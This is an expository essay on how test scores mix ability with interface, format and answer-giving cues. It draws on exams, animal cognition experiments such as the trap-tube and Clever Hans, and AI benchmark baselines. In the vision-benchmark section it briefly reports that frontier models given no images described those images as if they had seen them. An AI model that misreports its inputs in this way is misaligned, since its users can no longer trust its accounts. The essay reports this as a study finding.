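# Separating Ability from Interface and Format in Behavioural Tests

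## What a test score mixes together

In a behavioural test, an evaluator sets a subject a task, watches what the subject does, and infers something about what the subject is able to do. Examples include school examinations, the mazes and puppet shows that psychologists use to test rats and infants, and the benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with agreed answers) that AI researchers run on language models. The evaluator sees whether the subject succeeded, but success takes more than the ability the test is named after. The subject also has to perceive the material, work out what the task is and produce the right kind of response, all within limits of body, time and memory. Researchers who study animals, infants, school pupils and AI systems have developed methods for separating the ability from these other demands.

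### From question to mark

Suppose students have one hour to answer 20 algebra questions on a computer. Ana knows the algebra well but has barely used a keyboard. She needs three minutes to solve each problem and three more to type the solution, so she finishes only ten questions. She gets all ten right and scores 50%. Ben knows less algebra but types fluently. He attempts all 20 questions and gets 11 right, scoring 55%. If they had written their answers by hand, Ana would have beaten him easily. A teacher who treats the marks as a measure of algebra ability would rank the two students in the wrong order.

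Typing is only one of the steps that affect a student's mark, and any of them can go wrong. First, the screen may blur a fraction or split an equation across two lines. The student then has to understand the question, and an exam phrase such as "hence or otherwise" may mean nothing to someone from another school system. After doing the algebra, the student has to enter the answer with the keyboard and equation editor before time runs out. Finally, a marking program that stores the answer as 0.5 may reject 1/2. A student whose correct answer is rejected gets the same zero as a student who had no idea how to begin.

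Small losses compound along the chain from ability to score. Suppose a student can solve every problem on the paper, and presentation, understanding, response and scoring each go well 95% of the time, independently of one another. The expected mark is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. A student who has no trouble with those four links but can solve only 81% of the problems has about the same expected mark. The evaluator can't separate ability from the other losses using the mark alone. That takes a second measurement under changed conditions, or an assumption about how often the links fail.

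An *ability* is what the evaluator wants to measure, here algebra. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, defines what it calls a capability more exactly, as a latent property of a system (one that nobody observes directly) that explains and predicts success across tasks and consistently improves results when the system has more of it. This definition separates properties of the subject from properties of the test items, so performance depends on how much ability the subject has and how much each item requires.

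The *interface* is everything through which the subject receives the task and acts on it, including the display, apparatus, controls and answer channel. The *format* is the form of the question and answer, such as multiple choice or free response, text or image. An *auxiliary demand* is something the subject must do to succeed that isn't part of the ability being tested, like Ana's typing. For an AI model, much of the interface is software. A language model on its own only produces text, so to edit a file it needs a program that shows it the file and carries out the edit. The software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory and passes on its actions is called the *harness*, or scaffold.

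Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that removing an auxiliary demand makes a test purer, which is different from making it easier. In their example, larger numbers or a wider range of operations make an arithmetic test more difficult. Turning the sums into word problems or pictures changes the auxiliary demands but keeps the arithmetic the same, and some of these changes help, for instance when the story is about familiar things.

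Real test scores often mix more than two things. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates how much 19,535 benchmark items require each of several abilities. Every item requires language, so an evaluator cannot select a language-free subset. At least 99% require semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), and at least 99% require the integration and control of information. The items may still not make a good language test, because 97% of them require language only at the two lowest levels above zero. The paper cautions that a demand so common and so uniformly low may be hard to estimate.

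### Competence, context and irrelevant variance

Linguists met the problem in ordinary speech, where people who know their language well still make false starts and lose track of what they were saying. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. More broadly, competence is what a subject can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion.

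One of Chomsky's examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers get stuck, although the phrase only applies the ordinary rule for relative clauses twice. The students recognised a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Readers can work this out with pencil and paper. "The cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also puts one relative clause inside another, but it is easy to follow because the listener can deal with each piece as it arrives. In the difficult phrase, the listener has to remember "the man" and "the boy" while waiting for their verbs. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limited memory. He called the sentence grammatical but low in acceptability, and he thought no particular rule of grammar could exclude it.

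Chomsky acknowledged that competence cannot be observed directly and that he knew of no reliable procedure for measuring it, so linguists had to rely on native speakers' intuitions. Someone defending the claim that an ability exists can therefore blame every failure on performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction to AI systems without using the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This helps, but someone still has to decide which conditions count as ideal.

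Animal psychologists ran into the same difficulty when they compared species. In a reversal-learning experiment, an animal learns which of two stimuli earns food, and then the experimenter repeatedly swaps them. Rats get better at coping with the swap, but fish in the early experiments did not. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes a 1965 passage in which the psychologist M. E. Bitterman warned that the conditions of testing might be to blame, including sensory demand, motor demand, hunger and the attractiveness of the reward. He called such non-cognitive causes of success or failure *contextual variables*.

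Experimenters cannot simply give two species equal conditions. Bitterman (1975) explained in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* that nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how to compare the appeal of food pellets to a rat with that of worms to a goldfish. Experimenters can instead vary a condition and see whether the result changes. For example, rats that get food on only half of their training trials typically go on responding longer, once the food stops, than rats that got it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern when their training trials were well spaced, both when moderately hungry and when much hungrier, so a difference in hunger is unlikely to explain the contrast with rats. Reward, effort and sensory demand would still need testing, along with all their combinations, and Bitterman conceded that a full study would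 take on "tremendous proportions". The psychologist Euan Macphail, who proposed the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, objected that the list of such variables is endless.

Psychometricians, who study tests statistically, use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), distinguished two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when the wording of a question contains a clue, or when a musician in a sight-reading exam happens to have practised the piece. Messick also counted guessing and habits of responding as irrelevant sources. One such habit is *response bias*,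 a tendency to give the same answer, such as "yes", whatever the question.

Messick insisted that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, rather than of the test itself. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas arguably contaminates scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test of "mathematical power" should measure, because American mathematics teachers defined that term to include communication. The question of what counts as irrelevant, which Messick called "tricky and contentious", therefore depends on an argument about what the ability includes.

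The psychometric term is also narrower than the other two in one respect, because variance covers only differences between test-takers. If a bad screen lowers every student's score by exactly ten marks, it adds no variance, and a statistician looking only at how the students differ will not detect the problem. Comparing the same students on screen and on paper would reveal it.

### Two errors that pull against each other

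An evaluator can wrongly conclude that an ability is absent (a *false negative*) or that it is present (a *false positive*). Millière and Rathkopf illustrate these errors with a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety, and another who knows nothing but passes by cheating.

Infants are a standard case of a hidden ability. Firestone recounts in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that they stare longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. They also drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which might suggest otherwise, but poor control of their hands could explain this. The classic case of the opposite error, seeing an ability that isn't there, is Clever Hans, a horse whose apparent arithmetic relied on cues from the people questioning him.

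Removing an obstacle does not always uncover an ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired its syntax. Firestone says this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. That seems right, though some other obstacle may have remained.

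A control against one error can cause the other. Suppose Ana's teacher notices the typing problem and makes the exam multiple choice, with four options per question. Ana can now show what she knows. But a student who can solve only 8 of the 20 problems and guesses at the other 12 can expect to get three of those right by luck, for a total of 11, the same as Ben's old mark. A cleverer student, given an equation and four candidate values for *x*, can substitute each value to see which one works, which takes arithmetic but no algebra. If the teacher then requires full typed working, typing affects the scores again, and more than before. Where ability and interface may not be separable at all, there might be no version of the test that avoids both errors.

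Research communities tend to guard against one kind of error more closely than the other. Under Morgan's canon, a long-standing rule in comparative psychology, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one accounts for it adequately. Abramson (2023) still recommends the rule to students in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*. The canon protects against false positives, and researchers can guard against false negatives by attending to contextual variables. According to Millière and Rathkopf, people who study language models apply the competence–performance distinction almost exclusively to successes, asking whether a good score reflects real competence but taking a bad score at face value.

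Demanding test formats distort comparisons between models as well as judgements of a single model. Hu and Frank found that more demanding evaluation methods lowered language models' performance in all four areas they tested: analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. Performance fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training. An evaluator who uses a demanding format to compare a small model with a large one will therefore tend to overstate the difference in their abilities.

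### Acting on a score

Ana's teacher has to decide what to do about her 50%. Algebra lessons make sense if the mark reflects her algebra, but would waste her time if it reflects her typing. The stakes are higher when a test is used to compare groups. Abramson imagines that women outscore men on some intelligence test. Before anyone concludes that women are more intelligent, the researcher should vary the men's motivation, and then the test itself, to see whether the gap remains. Even if it does, the result supports a conclusion only about that particular task. Messick made a related distinction for tests that harm people's prospects. Harm caused by a flaw in the test is a measurement problem that testers should investigate, while harm caused by an accurate description of real differences is a question of social policy.

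People who act on AI scores face both errors. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the testers drew the behaviour out. It cites work by the evaluation group METR showing that, on certain tasks where a model acts as an agent, changing this "elicitation" made much more difference than changing the model version. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weak reassurance for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a poor harness may have caused the score and a better one could raise it.

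High scores can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in trials measuring how much AI assistance improves people's work, the AI may raise scores by making the work more fluent or longer, without improving the person's skill. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where companies report crashes and disengagements (occasions when the automated system stops driving). Even if the counts are accurate, a fleet that keeps to quiet roads could report few events without being any safer, so a low count is evidence of safety only once someone has established how the two are related.

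Some decisions do not require separating ability from interface and format. Messick allowed that an employer who wants to predict success in a job that takes both reading and subject knowledge can use a test that mixes them. Similarly, a company that will run the same model in the same harness on the same kind of task can mostly rely on the score. *Just aware enough* (2026) argues that evaluating tasks suits specialised AI systems, but that general systems should be evaluated for abilities, because their overseers need to predict what they will do outside test conditions.

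## Changing the apparatus to find out why an animal fails

Systematic variation is Bitterman's name for changing a condition of a test to see whether the result changes. The experimenter picks a contextual variable that might explain an animal's failure and tests animals at several values of it, as far apart as is practical, while keeping everything else the same. If the animals succeed at some values, the variable was at least part of the reason for the failure. If they fail at all of them, the variable is an unlikely explanation, and the experimenter tests another.

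Testing animals under a narrow range of conditions can mislead. Rats that have learned a maze for bran mash make more errors when the reward changes to sunflower seeds than rats that have had seeds all along. In a comparable experiment, goldfish that had earned 40 worms for striking a target went on striking just as fast when they earned only four. The goldfish may have come to expect a particular reward, as the rats seem to have done, but been tested under conditions that hid the effect. Experimenters have failed to find the effect even in rats when the rats were not very hungry, when the reward was sugar solution, and when a long interval separated the large reward from the small one.

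An animal's body sometimes suggests a likely reason for its failure. Gibbons travel by swinging from branches, and their long hands are bad at picking up a string that lies flat on a surface. A gibbon that ignores such a string might still know that pulling it would bring the food on the other end. When Benjamin Beck tested four gibbons on string problems in 1967, he raised the ends of the strings so that the animals could grasp them. They solved the simplest problem in about nine seconds on average. All four also solved a much harder problem, in which the correct pull first moved the food away from them, in about a minute and a half.

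Beck thought the gibbons did at least as well as chimpanzees. His results don't show how much raising the strings helped, because that would require a comparison with gibbons given flat strings. All of the gibbons also pulled the string on trials where it was not attached to the food. Beck put this down to interest in the string itself, but the gibbons may not have understood that the string had to be attached.

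### Pushing, raking and the trap-tube

Researchers spent some twenty years altering one apparatus, the trap-tube, and their conclusions about apes changed as they did so. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli introduced it in 1994 to find out whether capuchin monkeys understand cause and effect. A piece of food lies out of reach inside a narrow, transparent, horizontal tube, and a hole in the tube's floor opens into a trap. The animal can use a stick to push the food away from the hole and out of the end of the tube, but if it pushes the other way, the food drops into the trap.

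Few animals learned to avoid the trap. One of the four capuchins did, and so did two of five chimpanzees in a 1995 study. Accounts of a later replication by Daniel Povinelli differ. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, report that one chimpanzee succeeded, while Völter and Call (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, count three of seven. Animals that succeeded needed 50 to 200 trials.

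Even the successes were hard to interpret. The capuchin had learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the food. She kept doing this when the experimenters turned the tube upside down, which put the trap above the food, where it could no longer catch it. A chimpanzee could likewise learn the rule "push the food away from the trap" without understanding that things fall through holes.

The upside-down tube was meant to expose such rules, because an animal that understands the trap was expected to ignore a harmless one. But Völter and Call point out that adult humans also tend to avoid the harmless trap. They have no reason to stop, since avoiding it has no disadvantage. Continued avoidance is therefore not evidence for or against an ape's understanding, although ignoring the inverted trap is some evidence for it.

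The original tube also requires an awkward movement. Primates prefer to pull out-of-reach objects towards them, but here the stick could only push the food away. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, gave ten great apes a tube in which they could either push the food or rake it in. Nine of the ten preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee learned to avoid the trap within 24 to 60 trials, and stopped avoiding it when the tube was upside down. When the experimenters then gave the apes the original task, in which they had to push, the same three failed.

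The three apes that succeeded by raking failed once they had to push, even though their earlier practice with the tube should have helped them. So failure on the original tube is poor evidence that an ape knows nothing about traps. The study gives much less support to the idea that apes in general understand traps, because seven of the ten failed even when they could rake. Woodpecker finches also prefer to rake, but it helped them little. Martin-Ordas and colleagues describe an experiment in which only one of six finches solved the tube, after 100 trials, and that bird kept inserting its tool at both ends before it got the food.

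Povinelli had also tried a simpler layout, the trap-table. The table had two halves, each holding a piece of food with a rake already in place behind it. One half had a hole in the food's path, and the other had a painted rectangle of the same size. Overall, his six chimpanzees showed no preference for the rake on the safe side, and he concluded that they understood little about the trap.

Girndt, Meier and Call (2008), in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, tested 37 great apes. They varied the type of tool, the number of tools, the arrangement of the table, the rule for giving rewards, and whether the tools were already in position. According to Martin-Ordas and colleagues' summary, the position of the tool made the difference. Apes that inserted the tool themselves avoided the hole even on the first trial, before they could have learned from losing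 food, while apes that found the tools already in place did not avoid it. The study comes close to systematic variation as Bitterman described it, and its results make Povinelli's conclusion look premature. However, not every ape fails with pre-placed tools, since Inoue and Inoue reported in 2002 that a young gibbon chose the right one of two pre-placed rakes on 26 of 32 trials.

### Two traps that ought to be the same problem

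An ape that understands traps should be able to avoid more than one kind. Martin-Ordas and colleagues tested this with 20 apes and two tasks that they considered functionally equivalent. In one, food sat in the centre of a U-shaped platform with a trap to one side, and the ape had to use a stick to slide the food towards the safe arm. The other used a trap-tube in which the ape could either push or rake the food. Each ape had 36 trials on each task, except for one gorilla, which stopped cooperating after 30 trials with the tube.

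Of the 20 apes, 12 scored reliably above chance on the platform, eight did so on the tube, and five did so on both. If success on one task had no bearing on success on the other, we would expect 4.8 apes to succeed on both (20 × 12/20 × 8/20). The correlation between scores on the two tasks was only 0.13. A chimpanzee named Trudi got all 36 trials right on the platform but only 21 of 36 with the tube, which is close to guessing. Another chimpanzee, Sandra, got 17 right on the platform and 28 with the tube.

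One explanation is that the apes had merely learned which movement got the reward on each apparatus. They may instead have understood something about traps that they could express only through particular actions, like the apes that could rake but not push. Or their understanding may have been specific to each task, so that they didn't see the platform and the tube as the same problem. Martin-Ordas and colleagues favour the view that the apes had some causal knowledge, largely because of results from other experiments. Their own data don't show which explanation is right. On the first trial, 14 apes chose correctly on the platform and 12 with the tube, neither reliably better than the ten expected from guessing. With only 20 apes, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. The experiment doesn't support a general understanding of traps, but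 it can't rule out a moderate link between the tasks.

In the tube task, eight of these 20 apes beat chance within 36 trials, compared with one of 22 in the earlier ape studies. Raking can't fully explain the difference, because Mulcahy and Call had allowed it too. But the newer tubes were 40 cm long rather than 95, both were in a single cage instead of spanning two, and the apes saw two at once with the traps on opposite sides. Any of these changes might have helped, but because all three were made together, we can't tell from this comparison which did.

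### Taking the stick away

All these tasks still required a tool, so the animal had to manage the tool as well as the trap. Tests of what animals understand about objects often require tools, possibly because, as *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* suggests, researchers have concentrated on species that often use them in the wild.

Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, built a box with two traps in which chimpanzees could move the food with their fingers. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. In earlier studies, typically only one or two animals succeeded, but those studies used other apparatus and mostly other animals. To isolate the effect of the tool, they gave a new trap task to 15 chimpanzees in a 2 × 2 design. Seven had experience with the two-trap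 box and eight did not, and about half of each group had to use a tool. Both experience and the absence of a tool improved performance.

Unlike changing the tool alone, this design can show whether a tool hinders beginners more than experienced animals. Here it couldn't, because only one of the eight inexperienced chimpanzees solved the new task. Völter and Call objected that this was a *floor effect*, meaning that when nearly every animal fails, a harder condition can't lower the success rate much further. The result supports the claim that tools hinder chimpanzees on trap problems, but it provides little evidence about inexperienced animals.

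Völter and Call made that missing comparison with an upright maze. An ape slid a food pellet along a shelf until it dropped through a gap to the shelf below, and so on down three levels, while yellow blocks closed three of the ten gaps. Eleven apes moved the pellet with their fingers and ten used a stick. None had seen the maze before, and each faced 24 layouts of blocks twice. Random moves would have brought the pellet out on the first attempt 25% of the time. The apes using fingers succeeded 41.5% of the time. Those using a stick succeeded 29.2% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The advantage of fingers was clear only on layouts where the pellet could keep going in one direction. Where it had to turn back, the two groups did about equally badly.

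Seven apes that had mastered the maze with their fingers then tried it with a stick and with fingers again. They succeeded on the first attempt 77.4% of the time with the stick and 81.5% with fingers, a difference small enough to be chance. If the main problem were that the stick is hard to handle, these apes should also have done clearly worse with it. The comparison is imperfect because the seven were chosen for having already succeeded, and they had practised on several other versions of the maze in between.

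Völter and Call suggest that using a stick in a trap task means doing two tasks at once. The ape has to watch both how the stick moves the food and where the food is going, and these draw on the same limited attention. Once avoiding the blocks has become routine, the ape has enough attention left for the stick. I find nothing in the results that contradicts this, though the experiments did not measure attention directly.

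In the raking experiment, the wrong movement seemed to hide something the apes had already learned, whereas in the maze, the stick seems to have kept beginners from learning to avoid the blocks. An experimenter who sees only the failing score can't tell which problem the animal has. One way to find out is to train the animal on the easier interface before switching, as Völter and Call did.

An animal can learn to avoid a trap without understanding it. Seed and colleagues found that only one of the eight chimpanzees that mastered the two-trap box could transfer what it had learned to two further tasks that shared no visual cues with the box. Similarly, in 2006, seven of eight rooks learned to get food from a tube with one working trap and one harmless one, but six of those seven failed when the problem looked different. The animals that failed to transfer may have understood something too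 narrow to apply to the new tasks, or may have learned only what to avoid.

Völter and Call tried to separate understanding from cue-learning more directly. They painted the front of the maze black, leaving small windows that showed yellow where a gap was blocked and black where it was open. Eleven new apes, using their fingers, succeeded on the first attempt 24.2% of the time, no better than chance. The colours marked the traps as reliably as before, so the apes in the transparent maze had probably used the sight of the gap being blocked, not just its colour. But the black front also hid what happened to the pellet after a wrong move, which may account for some of the difference.

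### Checking the basics first

Before drawing any conclusion from an animal's failure, an experimenter can check three preconditions that Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) set out in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The animal must be able to perceive the apparatus and tell the stimuli apart, have the motor skill to work the apparatus, and be motivated enough to take part and pay attention.

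Experimenters can easily misjudge what an animal perceives. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind while most females are not, so a test with red and green objects could produce a false sex difference in intelligence. Experimenters therefore use yellow and blue, or black and white. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) describes a similar problem with rats. Monkeys given a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, learn to use the outcome of the first trial to choose correctly on the second about 98% of the time. Rats given a similar series reached only about 75%. When other experimenters used smells instead of objects, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys. A pre-test for perception requires the animal only to learn to tell one stimulus from another.

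A pre-test for motor skill can be the same task with the difficulty taken out. Martin-Ordas and colleagues gave their apes ten trials on a platform and tubes without traps, and moved on only when an ape retrieved the food smoothly. One gorilla needed a second session. If an animal can't make the movement at all, the experimenter has to rebuild the apparatus. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* used a trap-tube mounted on a stand with handles, so that dogs could tilt it and let the food roll out.

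Motivation can fade during a test, so a check at the start is not enough. In one memory experiment that Schubiger and colleagues describe, marmosets did the easiest version, with no delay, both before and after the harder ones. The second time, they still beat chance but did worse than the first. The memory demand was the same, which suggests that they were losing interest. Rewards can also interfere with performance, and the effect differs between species. Baboons and long-tailed macaques judged quantities better when they chose between sets of inedible tokens, whereas brown capuchins did better with food.

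An animal can pass all three checks and still fail because of the apparatus. Every ape in the stick group of the maze experiment used the stick to move the pellet without any training, and would presumably have passed a pre-test of stick use. The apes had trouble only when they had to use the stick and learn about the blocks at the same time. A pre-test that examines each demand separately will miss this kind of difficulty.

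### Macphail's endless list

Macphail proposed, as a null hypothesis to keep until evidence rules it out, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. On his view, when one species fails where another succeeds, the reason may always be a contextual variable that the experimenters have not yet found.

Experiments with pigeons give a reason to take the proposal seriously. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample and then chooses whichever of two other stimuli is the same. Experimenters then switch to new stimuli to test whether it has learned the general idea of sameness. Monkeys coped with the switch, but pigeons in the early studies mostly didn't. Colombo and Scarf trace the difference to two details of training. Pigeons that pecked the sample once, or not at all, failed with new stimuli, while pigeons that had to peck it 10 or 20 times succeeded.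 Another group failed even after 20 pecks, but these pigeons had trained with two stimuli instead of three. Two stimuli give only four possible displays, few enough to memorise, while three give 12. Pigeons trained with 20 pecks and three stimuli did as well as monkeys.

As Macphail pointed out, the list of contextual variables is endless, so experimenters can never finish testing his hypothesis, because someone can always attribute a failure to one more variable. No number of failures can therefore prove that a species lacks an ability, although a success can show that it has one if the experimenters have excluded simpler explanations.

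Colombo and Scarf reply that some variables are much more plausible explanations than others. Few people would attribute a species difference to a small difference in the size of the stimuli, but an apparatus that keeps an animal from seeing them properly is an obvious candidate. They accept that vertebrates do not differ in kind, but they think species differ in degree, because the experimenter has to arrange the conditions more carefully for some species than for others before the ability appears. That seems a sensible reading of the pigeon results, since if monkeys pick up the idea of sameness after one response and two stimuli, and pigeons need 20 pecks and three stimuli, the extra requirements are themselves a species difference.

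Bitterman had a practical standard for deciding when to stop testing. The wider the range of conditions under which an effect appears in one species and fails to appear in another, the more plausible it is that the second species lacks it. For example, extra training on a discrimination sometimes helps rats to reverse it later, but most experiments fail to find this effect even in rats, so its absence from two experiments with fish means little. Evolutionary relationships can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If an effect occurs in rats and monkeys but extensive research has failed to find it in goldfish or pigeons, a smaller number of failures should convince us that painted turtles lack it too.

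Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, think the evidence already counts against Macphail. They argue that if contextual variables explained the differences between species, distant relatives should differ more in performance, because their senses and bodies are harder to allow for. Yet great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can all follow food hidden in a container as the container moves behind screens, while many of their closer relatives fail. Four species of lemur fail this test but succeed when they can see the food itself moving between the screens. This easier version works as a pre-test because it shows that the lemurs can see the display, make the response and want the food. It rules out the most plausible contextual variables, but not all of them, since the harder version also takes longer to follow and may strain attention.

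## Removing cues that give the answer away

Rebuilding an apparatus guards against false negatives, but false positives need other controls. The best-known example of a false positive is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer by tapping a forefoot. Hans could apparently read, spell, add, name the day of the week for a date and identify musical notes.

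The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans in 1904. Pfungst recounts in *Clever Hans* (1911) that he tried each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when he didn't. To test reading, Pfungst's team held up number cards that only the horse could see. To test addition, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

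| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Keeping the answers from the questioner was not enough to remove the cues. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know the days in question. Hans failed with more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out.

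Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he couldn't see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the failures. In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. This gives Hans a score of about 53% without seeing anyone, and makes it seem that he didn't need visual signs.

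Hans's accuracy also depended on how far away the questioner stood. Hans was accurate at distances up to 3.5 metres, right about a third of the time at 4 to 4.5 metres, and never right beyond that. Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, believing that Pfungst was testing the horse's hearing.

The earlier trials had shown only that Hans needed something from the questioner, which turned out to be a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. About 25 more tests of this kind gave the same result.

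### What each control rules out

Keeping experimenters ignorant of the answer, or *blinding* them, prevents them from giving it away, even unknowingly. Experimenters can also get into position before the subject arrives and stay still, which removes the kind of cue Hans relied on, the timing of a movement. Schubiger and colleagues list studies in which an experimenter is already indicating which container holds food when the animal enters. Common marmosets did better under this arrangement, so the precaution need not make a test harder.

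Blinding does not prevent response bias. If the food is on the left in 14 of 20 trials, an animal that always goes left scores 70%. *Counterbalancing*, which means putting the food on each side equally often, lowers that animal's score to 50%. The order should also be random, because an animal can learn a simple alternation. Hans was prone to tap three times whatever the question. In 20 hearing tests where nobody could help him, he got only one right, the one whose answer was three. Adding answer choices also makes guessing less likely to succeed. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys performed better on a memory task when it offered many options, presumably because guessing was no longer worthwhile.

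Transfer tests, such as the tasks without shared visual cues that Seed and colleagues gave their chimpanzees, expose rules that work only on the training materials. A transfer test would not have exposed Hans, who could switch from sums to spelling to music because the questioner's head moved the same way each time. Conversely, blinding the experimenter would not have exposed a capuchin that always put the stick in at the end farther from the food.

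The broadest control is to withhold the information that the subject needs for the task. If the subject still does better than chance, it must be using some other cue. The experimenter doesn't have to guess that cue in advance, but identifying it takes further work.

### Leaving out half the question

In a *partial-input test*, AI researchers give a model only part of each question. If the missing part is necessary, the score should fall to chance. When some answers are more common than others, "chance" means the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

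The standard historical example is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. It should not be able to do this without seeing the premise.

Two groups trained models on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple text classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The classifier answered 67% of the questions correctly in SNLI, a large dataset built from image captions, where always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied writing, it scored about 53% against 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reported that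 their model clearly beat the most-common-answer baseline on six of ten datasets. It did no better than the baseline on the other four, but the baseline for one of those was 85%, so the model's raw score would have looked impressive without the comparison.

The clues came from the habits of the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one true, one false and one possibly true sentence. They often made a sentence false by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They made a sentence possibly true by adding a purpose, and true by making the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a true hypothesis for a premise about two dogs was "There are animals outdoors".

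### Answering without the image

The equivalent test for a vision benchmark is to ask the questions without the pictures. When *MMGist* (2026) did this with five recent models, they answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers college subjects. *Chimera* (2025), which tested 15 models with diagrams removed, calls this a "Clever-Hans shortcut".

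*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) reports that four frontier models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. The models often described the missing images as if they had seen them. The group also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

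The 70–80% figure doesn't correct for guessing. In one microscopy benchmark, for example, each question has five options, so guessing alone should give 20%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 69% with them, so it kept nearly half of its score. But it beat the guessing rate by 12 points without images and 49 with them, so it kept about a quarter of that margin.

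Benchmarks also vary widely in how much their images matter. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the images lowered six open models' scores by 34 to 61 points, even on the easiest version of the questions.

A model may answer correctly without seeing the image because it knows things about the world, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. It may also exploit an uneven distribution of answers in the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a benchmark in which books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involved them. In another, VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". Neither benchmark counterbalanced these answers, so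 a model can gain points without reasoning. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traced many no-image scores to models that always gave the same answer, which happened to be a common correct one.

To separate learnable patterns in a benchmark's text from prior knowledge, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every question. On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, so the text did contain such patterns. On MMMU, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. GPT-4o's success there seems to come mostly from prior knowledge.

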